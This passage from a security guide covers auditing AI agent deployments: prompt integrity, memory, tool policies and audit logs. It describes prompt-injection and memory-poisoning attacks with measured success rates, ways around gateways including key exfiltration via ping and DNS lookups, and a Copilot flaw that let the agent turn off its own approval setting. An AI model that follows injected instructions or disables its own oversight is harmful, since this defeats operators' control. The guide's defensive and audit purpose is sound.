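Secrecy is thus most useful when a defence works only as long as attackers don't know about it. The owner of a prompt containing such a defence should raise its confidentiality grade and also look for a stronger defence, since attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. For example, the owner could move the refund limit into code that is kept out of the model's input. While the limit is in the prompt, integrity matters more than confidentiality, because someone who could edit the prompt could raise the limit to $5,000. The code-maintenance agent's prompt contains no defence that depends on secrecy, so its confidentiality grade stays LOW.

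### Grok's system prompt

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorized and circumvented its review process. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they did it. Grok's replies blaming a "rogue employee" are not evidence of who edited its prompt.

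The asset was Grok's system prompt, and xAI did not meet the objective of preventing unreviewed changes to it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. After the later incident, xAI promised further checks on prompt changes, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub.

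Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for bad changes, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. On 7 July 2025, an update to other code brought outdated instructions back into use for Grok on X for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed the resulting antisemitic posts partly on a line that had never appeared in the published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. The published files are also templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, so even a current copy isn't the exact text the model receives.

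### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, reported in March 2026 that its AI agent had broken into Lilli's database. The table compares CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* with McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026).

| Question | CodeWall's claim | McKinsey's account |
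|---|---|---|
| Was there a flaw? | Yes, and it needed no login | Yes, and McKinsey fixed it within hours |
| What data was exposed? | The whole production database, including 46.5 million chat messages | An investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party accessed client data |
| Could an intruder change the prompts? | Yes, because they were in the same database | Not mentioned |

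CodeWall says an attacker "could have rewritten" the prompts but does not claim to have changed any. McKinsey has confirmed that a flaw existed, but the claim that the prompts were writable comes only from CodeWall, in a post that also advertised its product. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an outside commentary, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence.

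If CodeWall is right, the assets were Lilli's system prompts, and McKinsey did not meet the objective that only an approved release process can change them. CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. That depends on the system, since many databases can record every change. A separate check of the prompt would also detect the new text.

### Memory that the agent writes

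An agent's conversation doesn't carry over from one run to the next, so a memory system saves parts of it as notes or extracted facts. When a later run starts, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. A sentence from a customer's issue can therefore appear in a prompt weeks later as the agent's own note about how the team works.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of poisoning succeeds. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and ran them with five memory systems. In each sequence, they added hostile text to one tool result, normally during the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows results for 93 sequences that each involved only one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

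| Memory system | Sequences where it stored the text | Later tasks where it retrieved the text | Later tasks where the agent did what the attacker wanted | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Tailoring the text to each memory system raised the share of affected sequences for all five, to 71 percent for A-MEM. The attack was weaker when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks mixed all four kinds of work. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most about 5 percent of later tasks, probably because more entries competed for retrieval. But with Memora, 45 percent of those sequences still had at least one such task. A new deployment with an almost empty memory is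 probably the most exposed.

The hostile text also spread. In about 40 percent of the later tasks where A-MEM retrieved it, at least one copy was in an entry that the system had written or changed after the original session. Deleting the first bad entry would have left those copies behind.

Blocking changes to an agent's memory makes the memory much less useful. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) told an OpenClaw agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory and identity files. The share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87 to 5 percent on average, but the share of legitimate updates that went through fell from 100 percent to between 0.5 and 13 percent, depending on the model. A person could approve the legitimate updates, but an agent that runs 100 times a day and writes three notes per run would need 300 approvals a day.

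The example company decides not to review every note. It deletes notes after 90 days and keeps a separate memory for each repository, so that a hostile issue in one can't directly affect runs in another. It also adopts the rule in *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that remembered text can never grant permission. A note that reads "an engineer has approved direct writes to the main branch" therefore has no effect on what the gateway allows.

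### Auditing prompts and memory

The company keeps its prompts, templates and skills under version control, which records who made each change and who approved it. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites research that found prompt changes are often poorly documented, so engineers also have to give a reason for each change.

The auditor lists every account that can write to each of the six kinds of text. The list should include database accounts and programs, since the Lilli report describes a route that bypassed the normal editing page. The auditor then runs a secret scanner over the prompts, skills and memory. Someone should also read the prompts for things a scanner would miss, such as the refund limit.

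#### Comparing the prompt sent with the approved one

A file in version control shows what the company approved, but the model may have received different text. The harness can't be the only program that compares the two, because someone who altered the harness could make it report the approved hash while sending something else. Model requests already pass through the gateway, so the gateway can hash each system prompt and refuse any request whose hash doesn't match the approved one.

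A template complicates this because a new date changes the hash. The gateway fills in the approved template itself with that run's values and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the prompt sent. It accepts only values in a narrow format, such as a valid date or the name of a listed repository. Instruction files and skills get separate hashes, so a mismatch shows which part changed.

To test this, the auditor changes one word in a test copy's prompt, then tries an old version the company has withdrawn. The gateway should refuse both. The auditor includes the old version because a once-approved prompt can return by accident, as Grok's outdated instructions did.

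#### What a matching hash leaves out

The hash covers only the system prompt, but the model also reads the text after it and may follow instructions in it. Suppose an agent makes 200 model requests in a run and, before the third, reads a customer's issue containing hidden instructions. All 200 requests begin with the approved system prompt, so all 200 hashes match, even if the agent follows the hidden instructions from the third request onwards. Hashing the issue as well would show only whether the customer's text had been altered.

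The agent may also ignore an approved prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which compliance with a set of rules was 67 percent when the rules were only in the prompt and 88.3 percent when software outside the model checked them.

#### Restoring a clean state

Each memory entry should record the run that wrote it and the issues, files, tool results and earlier memory entries that the run had read. The source matters because *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned entries from tool results and other agents corrupted behavior more often than those from user input.

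Suppose an engineer discovers on Thursday that an issue from Monday put a hostile note into memory. The company can restore Sunday's snapshot, which loses all 120 notes written since. Or it can mark the hostile note, then mark every note written by a run that retrieved a marked note. It repeats the second step until it finds no more. If this marks nine notes, the company deletes them and keeps the other 111. Tracing fails if the records are incomplete. The agent can work without its notes, so the company should restore the snapshot when in doubt.

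Engineers also have to stop the runs in progress, because their conversations may already contain the hostile note. They then check the pull requests from affected runs. A run may have copied the note into an instruction file, and restoring the memory would not remove that copy. To rehearse this, the auditor plants a harmless marked note in a test copy, lets several runs retrieve it, restores the memory and searches for the mark.

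### The register rows

The first row replaces the earlier row for the system prompt. No integrity objective keeps hostile text out of issues, because customers are supposed to write them.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and templates | Source repository and settings file on the company cluster | Head of developer tools | Only the release service and cluster administrators can change the production copy; runs start only with a version that two engineers approved; the gateway refuses any other; alert within five minutes of any other change | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | On a test copy, edit as a developer, then as an administrator; try to start a run; send a changed and a withdrawn prompt through the gateway; time the alert | 15 January 2027 |
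| List of approved prompt hashes | Gateway | Head of security operations | Changes need two engineers' approval; the gateway refuses a withdrawn version within 10 minutes | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW, Rev HIGH | Try a change with one approval; withdraw a test version and time the last accepted request | 15 January 2027 |
| Instruction files | Source repositories | Repository administrator | Runs load them only from the main branch; changes need approval from an engineer who did not assign the issue | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Put a harmless marked instruction on another branch and start a test run there | 15 January 2027 |
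| Skills | Source repository | Head of developer tools | Runs load only versions whose text and scripts two engineers have reviewed | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Change one line of a test skill and try to load it | 15 January 2027 |
| Long-term memory | Database on the company cluster, plus snapshots | Head of developer tools | Runs can read and add notes only for their own repository; every note records its run and sources; no run can change a snapshot; staff can restore a clean state within four hours | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Acc HIGH | Read another repository's notes from a test run; try to change a snapshot; plant a marked note and time its removal | 15 January 2027 |
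| Internal documents that the agent searches | Company wiki | Head of developer tools | Only staff can edit them; every change names its author | C MODERATE, I MODERATE, A LOW, Acc MODERATE | Try an edit from a customer account; trace a sample of recent changes | 15 January 2027 |

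## Tool policies

Customers can put hostile instructions into issues, and the agent may follow them. The tool policy limits the damage because it is enforced outside the model and restricts which tool calls the agent can make and with which arguments. The policy has five parts, and an attacker who controls any one of them can defeat it.

| Part | In the example | How someone could defeat the policy |
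|---|---|---|
| Rules | A run may open a pull request only in the issue's repository | Delete the rule |
| Data that the rules consult | The agent's five repositories, each run's issue, the approved tool descriptions | Add a sixth repository |
| Engine | A program that compares each call with the rules and answers "allow" or "deny" | Replace it with one that always allows |
| Enforcement point | The gateway, which forwards or refuses the call | Reach a tool server without the gateway |
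| Approval settings | An engineer must approve any pull request that changes pipeline files | Switch approval off |

The company requires approval for pipeline files because the pipeline runs a pull request's code before anyone reviews it. It sets this objective:

*The gateway checks every tool call before a tool server receives it. The agent can't change any part of the policy. If a check gives no answer, the gateway refuses the call.*

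*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the first requirement complete mediation and the second tamper resistance. Of the eleven attacks it analyzes, three violated complete mediation and two violated tamper resistance.

Policy languages treat missing rules differently. Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, denies any request that no rule permits. In Rajagopalan and Rao's policy language, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so if a team's policy failed to load, the agent would have to obey only the broader company policy.

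### One tool call through the policy

Suppose the agent has fixed the date parser and asks to open a pull request. The company writes its rules in Cedar, where a request has four parts (*AutoCedar*, 2026).

| Part | Value in this call | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Code-maintenance agent | Workload certificate |
| Action | Open a pull request | Tool name in the call |
| Resource | The `date-parser` repository | Arguments in the call |
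| Context | The engineer, the issue's repository and the changed files | Delegated token, issue tracker and arguments |

This rule permits the call:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"code-maintenance",
  action == Action::"open_pull_request",
  resource in RepositoryGroup::"agent-repositories"
) when {
  resource == context.issue_repository
};
```

Another rule forbids changes to pipeline files without an engineer's approval. Cedar allows a call only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. This call doesn't change any pipeline files, so the engine returns "allow", and the gateway logs the decision and forwards the call.

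The gateway has to get the issue's repository from the issue tracker. If it took that value from the model's arguments, an agent following hidden instructions could name the same wrong repository twice and pass the check.

*AgentCap* (2026) lets policy authors mark the user's task as trusted and retrieved text as untrusted, so a policy can permit a payment the user requested but reject a recipient's name that came from a document. However, it is hard to track where an argument came from after the model has reworded it. The system built by Zhang and colleagues compares arguments with text the agent has read, and in their tests it failed to catch a rewritten argument. It also issued denials in six of their eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

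The call that runs must be the one the engine checked. In *AgentCap*, the engine issues a token for one action, resource and session, with a time limit and a call limit, and the gateway verifies it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a restriction can get lost between components even when each one enforces its own rules correctly. For example, the gateway might check a field called `repository` while the tool server still accepts an older field called `repo`. A call with both fields could pass the check for one repository and change another. The company therefore has the gateway refuse any call with a field it doesn't recognize.

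### Tool lists, argument rules and human approval

| Control | Example | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | The agent can open pull requests but not merge them | Little, until the tools change | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Rules on arguments | Pull requests go only to the issue's repository | Someone has to maintain rules for each tool, and some legitimate calls fail | Harmful content in permitted values, and harmful sequences of permitted calls |
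| Human approval | An engineer approves changes to pipeline files | Staff time and delays | Requests that the approver misunderstands or doesn't read |

A list of permitted tools is easy to check but crude. In the Claude Code case, API keys leaked through `ping`, a permitted command that tests a network connection. A rule limiting the addresses `ping` could contact might have prevented the leak.

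Argument rules usually check one call at a time. Cedar does not track earlier requests, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes as a limitation for agents whose actions depend on order. To enforce "at most three pull requests per run", the gateway has to keep a count and include it in each request's context. The count then becomes part of the policy's data, and resetting it would let the agent exceed the limit. To enforce order, Rajagopalan and Rao use signed statements that an earlier step has finished, for example that a program has anonymized the data before the agent exports it.

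A person approving an agent's actions can judge whether a permitted action makes sense, which fixed rules can't do. But Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue among the remaining risks of his framework. He suggests measuring how many approvals each incident requires but hasn't done so. His design reduces the number by pairing each tool that changes something with one that only proposes the change, such as by opening a pull request. Each approval expires and covers only one tool with exact arguments, so an agent can't reuse it for a different call.

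### Auditing a published admission policy

Kubernetes has built-in admission policies that check the contents of a request, much as the company's admission webhook checks images. Podala Narasimha's paper includes one meant to stop agents from deleting workloads (the programs running on a cluster) or scaling them to zero copies. The cluster enforces the policy, so it can still work if an agent gets around the gateway. Podala Narasimha reports no measured results and calls the examples illustrative, so the policy's text is the only evidence of what it would stop.

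According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a policy applies only to requests that match its resource list and other conditions. The list printed there includes only Deployments, which keep a set number of copies of a program running, and StatefulSets, which do the same for programs that need stable storage.

| Request from an agent's account | Effect of the printed policy |
|---|---|
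| Delete a Deployment or StatefulSet | Denies it |
| Delete a DaemonSet, which runs a copy of a program on each machine | None |
| Delete a Job, which runs a task until it finishes | None |
| Delete a bare pod, which Kubernetes won't replace | None |
| Change the image in the gateway's own Deployment | Allows it |

Where the policy has no effect, only the cluster's roles limit what an agent can delete. An agent whose role lets it delete DaemonSets could remove the log collector from every machine. Podala Narasimha recommends read-only roles by default, so a careful deployment might still block the deletion. But a reviewer who trusted the policy's error message, that agents may not delete workloads, would overestimate the protection. The policy's `Fail` setting doesn't help, because it rejects requests when a check produces an error, not when the policy doesn't match them.

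The last row of the table comes from a mismatch between two of the paper's examples. The policy protects the `agents` namespace and any namespace whose name begins with `kube-`, but the network rules put the gateway in `agentgateway-system`.

The policy may also miss most of the requests it was written for. It applies only to accounts in the `agents` namespace. In the paper's architecture, tool servers make the changes, using accounts in another namespace. According to the paper, the policies should cover those accounts too, but the printed condition doesn't include them.

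The rule against scaling to zero accepts any request without a `replicas` field. Software often omits number fields set to zero, so a request to scale to zero could pass the rule. The auditor should try scaling a test program to zero both by editing its Deployment and through the separate scaling interface.

A safer version would stop agents' and tool servers' accounts from deleting any kind of object, apart from listed exceptions. Kubernetes can't check field names in advance in a policy whose resource list uses a wildcard, so the scaling rule should be in a separate policy that names each kind. Agents' roles also must not let them edit the binding that puts a policy into effect, because Kubernetes doesn't let admission policies protect bindings.

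### Comparing two policies with a solver

Suppose an engineer splits the company's pull-request rule into two shorter ones. The first allows pull requests in the agent's five repositories, and the second allows them in the issue's repository. A pull request now has to satisfy only one of the rules, so a run working on `date-parser` can also open one in the billing repository. Ordinary tests could easily miss the mistake, because legitimate pull requests still work and the gateway still rejects those in repositories that neither rule covers.

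A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Cedar's analysis tool turns both versions of the policy into formulas and has the solver look for a request that one version allows and the other denies. Here it would find a request with an issue in `date-parser` and a pull request in the billing repository. If no such request exists, the solver proves that the two versions always give the same answer, which a test suite can't do because it covers only the requests that someone thought to include.

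Rewriting a policy can also make it too strict. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the new version of a photo-sharing policy looked equivalent to the old one but blocked owners from viewing their own private photos.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents machine-checked proofs that the translation into formulas is correct. The median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve for each of eight example applications, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of them. Torlak works at AWS, but the proofs are public.

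The company can also write a limit as a Cedar policy, such as "no call changes the main branch", and have the solver check that the tool policy allows no call that the limit forbids.

The results depend on three assumptions:

- The solver itself works correctly.
- The schema, which lists the kinds of agents, actions and arguments, matches the real calls.
- The data is well formed, so that every repository the rules mention exists, for example.

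Well-formed data can still be wrong. If someone adds a sixth repository to the agent's group, the rules don't change, so the solver finds no difference. The solver also can't show that the gateway enforces the policy's decision or that either version of the policy expresses what the company wanted. Podala Narasimha's printed policies use other languages, so a company that copied them would need different tools to analyze them.

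### When a tool changes after approval

A rule that permits `open_pull_request` permits whatever the tool server does under that name. If an update adds an option to merge the pull request automatically, the old rule may allow that too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore calls for reviewing existing permissions again when a tool's behavior changes. The company treats tool descriptions, including the list of fields each tool accepts, as part of the policy's data.

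*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that 32.5 percent of the original tools had changed and another 22.1 percent had been deprecated. Most of these changes were presumably routine, but *MCP-38* (2026) reported in March that MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The company's gateway therefore blocks any tool whose description no longer matches its approved hash.

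A matching hash doesn't show that the tool still does the same thing, because the server's code can change while the description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeats test calls and compares the answers with those recorded at approval. In one case, the answers drifted even though the tool's version number didn't change. In an experiment with 16 tasks in which tools changed after approval, the check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. Some differences are harmless, and *ProbeID* excluded three of its ten apparent changes, including one caused by the measuring computer.

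The company can pin its own three tool servers by image digest, but it would have to repeat test calls to check a supplier's remote server. It should repeat them for every remote server, because *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found over an 89-day period that focusing on servers with a history of changes leaves too many others unchecked.

### Settings that the agent can write

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code could change project files without asking the user. One of these files contained the editor's settings, including one that turned off approval for the agent's later actions. The approval setting was an asset that the agent should not have been able to change, and Copilot did not meet that objective. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

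The example company stores its policy rules in a source repository that it keeps off the agent's list, so the agent can't propose changes to its own rules. The gateway's counts and approval records also need protection. Zhang and colleagues treat this kind of stored state as a protected asset.

### Auditing the tool policy

#### Finding paths around the gateway

AWS says its gateway enforces policy only on calls routed through it. From within a test run, the auditor tries to contact each tool server, the source repository and an outside website without going through the gateway. Every attempt should fail.

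The auditor also checks name lookups, which programs use to find a website's network address. Podala Narasimha's network rules let an agent look up any name. In the Claude Code case, the keys were sent out inside a name lookup. The company should allow lookups only for the names the agent needs.

Commands that the harness runs itself, such as the tests for a bug fix, never reach the gateway, so the auditor has to check what the container and the network allow those commands to do.

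#### Testing the decisions

The auditor makes these calls from a test run with a valid identity.

| Call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open a pull request in the issue's repository | Allowed |
| Open one in another of the agent's repositories | Refused |
| Merge a pull request | Refused |
| Change a pipeline file without approval | Held until an engineer decides |
| Change one argument after an engineer approves the call | Refused |
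| Add a field that the gateway doesn't recognize | Refused |
| Make a valid call while the policy engine is stopped | Refused |

The auditor should look at the test repository as well as the gateway's log. AWS offers a log-only mode that records the engine's decisions without enforcing them, so a log full of denials could come from a policy that blocks nothing.

Calls that should succeed need tests too. Podala Narasimha's approval table lets agents restart programs in development without approval, but his printed gateway rules permit restarts only in production namespaces, and only with approval. Under those rules, agents could not restart anything in development.

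#### Checking the rules and tool descriptions

For each of the policy's five parts, the auditor lists every person and program that can change it. The list should include whoever can edit the repository group or the approval settings, even though those edits don't change the rules themselves. The auditor then tries to change each part with the agent's credentials.

Next, the auditor compares every live tool description with its approved hash, then changes one word in a tool description on a test server. The gateway should block that tool until its owner reviews the change.

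#### Reviewing exceptions and approvals

Every exception to the policy needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The auditor tries a call under an expired exception to check that the gateway refuses it.

Suppose engineers approved 588 of 600 requests (98 percent) in the past 90 days. The agent may rarely ask for anything unreasonable, or the engineers may approve requests without reading them. If half the approvals took less than five seconds, the second explanation is more likely. To test it, the auditor can insert 10 harmless requests with obvious mistakes, such as a pipeline change unrelated to the issue. If engineers approve four of them, the company shouldn't rely on approval alone. It could turn the most common decisions into argument rules so that engineers have fewer requests to read.

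### The register rows

The gateway's settings already have a row among the management interfaces.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool policy rules | Policy repository and gateway | Head of security operations | Changes need two engineers' approval and a solver comparison with the old version; no agent can propose or make a change | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Try a change with one approval and with the agent's credentials; compare live and approved rules | 15 January 2027 |
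| Policy data | Gateway's database | Repository administrator | Only the gateway can change counts and run records; adding a repository needs two engineers' approval | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Add a repository with one approval; try to reset a count from a test run | 15 January 2027 |
| Policy engine and enforcement point | Gateway | Head of platform engineering | Every tool call passes through them; the gateway refuses calls when the engine gives no answer; service resumes within one hour of an outage | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE | Contact each tool server directly from a test run; stop the engine, make a valid call and time the recovery | 15 January 2027 |
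| Approval settings and exceptions | Gateway | Head of security operations | No agent can change them; each approval covers one exact call and expires after 30 minutes; every exception has an owner and an expiry date | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW, Auth HIGH, Acc HIGH | Change an approved call; use an expired approval and an expired exception; insert test requests with obvious mistakes | 15 January 2027 |
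| Approved tool descriptions | Gateway | Head of developer tools | The gateway blocks a tool within five minutes of a change to its description or fields; only two engineers together can approve the new version | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Change one word on a test server and time the block; compare all live descriptions with their hashes | 15 January 2027 |

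## Telemetry and audit records

Telemetry includes logs of single events, metrics such as calls per minute, and traces, which link the steps of one task. Audit records are the telemetry that lets the company work out afterwards who did what. For example, an auditor can tell that engineers approve requests in under five seconds only if the gateway recorded when each request arrived and when somebody answered it.

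| Record | Who writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | Gateway | What the agent had read before it acted |
| Tool calls | Gateway and tool servers, separately | What the agent asked for and what the tool server did |
| Policy decisions | Gateway | Which version of the rules allowed or refused a call |
| Approvals | Gateway | Who approved which exact call |
| Identity and permission changes | Identity server, vault and cloud console | Whether someone widened the agent's access beforehand |
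| Cluster audit log | Kubernetes API | Who changed programs, roles or settings |
| Network log | Cluster's network software | Connections that bypassed the gateway |

The harness also keeps a log, but an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to write anything in it, so investigators should check it against the gateway's records.

### One identifier for the whole run

Suppose a pull request from the agent turns out to contain a serious bug. To find out how it came about, investigators need records from at least four programs, and a shared trace identifier joins them:

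1. When an engineer assigns the issue, the service that starts runs creates a random identifier and records it with the issue number and the engineer's name.
2. The harness sends the identifier with every model request and tool call. For tool calls, a convention in the Model Context Protocol puts it in a field called `traceparent`, inside the message's `_meta` section.
3. The gateway records it with the policy decision and any approval, then passes it on.
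4. The tool server records it beside the number of the pull request that it opened.

An investigator can use the pull request's number to find the identifier, and then everything else the run did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how programs record and send telemetry, shows what such a trace looks like in *Inside the LLM Call*. An `invoke_agent` entry covers the run, with a `chat` entry below it for each model request and an `execute_tool` entry for each tool call.

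Podala Narasimha wants the same trace to include approvals and actions at the Kubernetes API. Kubernetes gives each API request its own audit identifier, so a tool server that calls the API should record both the trace identifier and the audit identifier. Network logs usually have neither, so investigators have to match them by address and time.

A hijacked harness could also send another run's identifier, which would make an innocent engineer appear responsible. The gateway therefore checks that the identifier belongs to the run named in the delegated token.

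These fields tie an action to a person, an agent and an approval:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the work? | Engineer's name from the delegated token, issue number |
| Which agent acted? | Workload identity, run identifier, image digest, system prompt hash |
| What did it do? | Tool name, arguments, tool call identifier, result |
| Why was the call permitted? | Policy version, matching rule, decision |
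| Who approved it? | Approver's name, time, hash of the exact call they saw |
| When did it happen? | Time, and a sequence number from the gateway |

The approval needs the hash because an approver's name alone doesn't show what they agreed to. If the agent changed an argument afterwards, the hash of the executed call wouldn't match the one in the approval.

### Four objectives for the records

*Every model request, tool call, policy decision and approval leaves a record. Nobody can alter or delete a record unnoticed. Only people who need a record can read it. Investigators can search the records during an incident, even if the cluster is down.*

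To meet the first objective, the gateway writes one record before it forwards a call and another when the result arrives. A crash between the two leaves the first record without a second. If the gateway can't write the first record, it refuses the call, so an outage of the log store stops the agent. The company accepts this because the agent's availability is graded LOW.

The company never samples its audit records, because sampling would defeat the same objective. Many tracing tools keep only a fraction of traces to save storage. A 10 percent sample is fine for measuring how fast the agent works, but it would lose nine out of ten hostile runs on average.

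The third objective, showing unusual use to the staff who might recognize it, can also fail if too few people can see the records. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Thieves used a stolen API key for three weeks and consumed $600,000 worth of free credits. METR's usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that exceeded rate limits. A better dashboard might not have been enough, because METR often runs large evaluations and was used to odd errors.

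### Defaults and official advice

By default, a standard trace contains much less than an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells the makers of tracing software not to capture instructions, model inputs or model outputs unless the user opts in. It describes three options:

- Record no content, which is the default.
- Put the content in the trace itself, for example in a test environment.
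- Store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry.

Tool arguments and results are opt-in too. A default trace of the date-parser fix would therefore show when the agent called `open_pull_request`, but not in which repository. GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code has the same default.

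OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. If an update renames a field, a saved search for the old name could return nothing, and an auditor could mistake the empty result for a sign that there were no problems.

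The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to record much more than OpenTelemetry's default, including user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, identity and privilege changes, and the information that tools retrieved. The two documents differ mainly because they have different audiences. OpenTelemetry sets a default for software whose makers don't know where the telemetry will go, while the agencies address organizations that can choose their own storage.

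The agencies want alerts when an agent's stated intentions don't match its behavior, so I think investigators should check recorded reasoning against the tool calls before accepting it as an explanation.

The agencies warn that agent logs get large and repetitive. One cause is that the harness resends the conversation with every model request. If a run makes 200 requests and each adds 500 tokens, the conversation ends at 200 × 500 = 100,000 tokens. Storing every request in full would take 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10,050,000 tokens, about 100 times as many. The company stores each new message once, with a hash of the full prompt. When the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, the gateway stores that version in full, because otherwise nobody could reconstruct what the model received next.

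### Keeping content without creating a new target

If the company follows OpenTelemetry's default, investigators can see that a run opened a bad pull request but not the sentence in the customer's issue that caused it. If it records everything, one store will contain all the sensitive text that the runs have read.

The company chooses the third option. Audit records without message content stay for one year in the log store, where the agent's developers can read them. Prompts, replies, tool arguments and results go to a separate content store for 90 days. The audit records keep only a few named arguments, such as the repository. The earlier rule that allowed access only during an open incident now applies to the content store.

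The longer period is for intrusions that take months to discover. For example, when Salesloft revoked the stolen Drift tokens on 20 August 2025, records kept for 90 days would have gone back only to 22 May, about two months after the intrusion began.

Redaction further reduces what a thief could get. The gateway replaces each credential in a message with a keyed fingerprint. Investigators can still tell whether the same key appeared in two runs, which is usually all they need. The gateway leaves other text alone because hidden instructions can look like meaningless characters, and a broad filter might delete that evidence. Some credentials will get past the filter, so the content store still needs strict access rules.

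OpenTelemetry lets a program edit the content before it leaves the process, and this step can run even for traces that sampling discards. The example company edits the content at the gateway instead, because a hijacked harness could skip the step.

#### Three exposures

In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its logging could expose API keys. If a custom guardrail (a check on requests and replies) returned the whole request, LiteLLM could log it with the credentials in plain text. The credentials could then appear in spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the telemetry system could read them. The assets were the keys, and the unmet objective was to keep usable secrets out of telemetry. Model calls still worked normally, so users had little reason to look for a problem.

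Braintrust, which sells monitoring for AI applications, found suspicious activity in one of its AWS accounts on 4 May 2026. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the intrusion may have exposed the keys that connect to customers' AI models. Braintrust told customers to replace them. The keys were the assets, and Braintrust did not meet the objective of letting only authorized people and programs into the account that held them. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every tool like Braintrust's becomes a "credential warehouse". A company can reduce this risk by giving its monitoring service copies of the telemetry but no key that can call a model.

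Model providers and resellers also have copies of the prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes an experiment by the security firm Dragos, which put decoy credentials and links in nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. Resellers in one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging, without exploiting any flaw. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred decoy AWS keys from a hosting provider and tested some within hours. The assets were the prompts, and the providers did not meet the objective that only those who must read a prompt to answer it can do so. Cybernews gives no breakdown by provider, so the results don't show how likely a leak is at any one of them. They are a good reason to remove credentials from a prompt before the gateway forwards it, as the example company does.

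### Hash chains

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to old records:

1. The log store hashes the first record.
2. It joins that hash to the second record and hashes the two together.
3. It repeats this for every new record, so the newest hash depends on all the records so far.

The audit records in Li's runtime layer form a hash chain, so if someone changes a record, its hash and every later hash no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log store can recalculate the chain. Li's threat model assumes that nobody has taken over the machine itself.

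The company therefore copies the newest hash every minute to a separate cloud account that the cluster's administrators can't access. An intruder can then alter records undetected only if they were written after the last copy. The saved hash also reveals whether someone has deleted the latest records it covers, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the shortened chain would still be valid.

### Merkle trees

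Checking one old record against the newest hash of a chain can mean recalculating a million hashes, and the checker needs all the later records to do it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. With eight records, it works like this:

1. The log store hashes each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again to get two hashes, and then one, called the root.

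An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, the store supplies three hashes: the one for record 4, the one covering records 1 and 2, and the one covering records 5 to 8. The checker hashes record 3, combines the result with these three in turn, and compares the outcome with a saved root.

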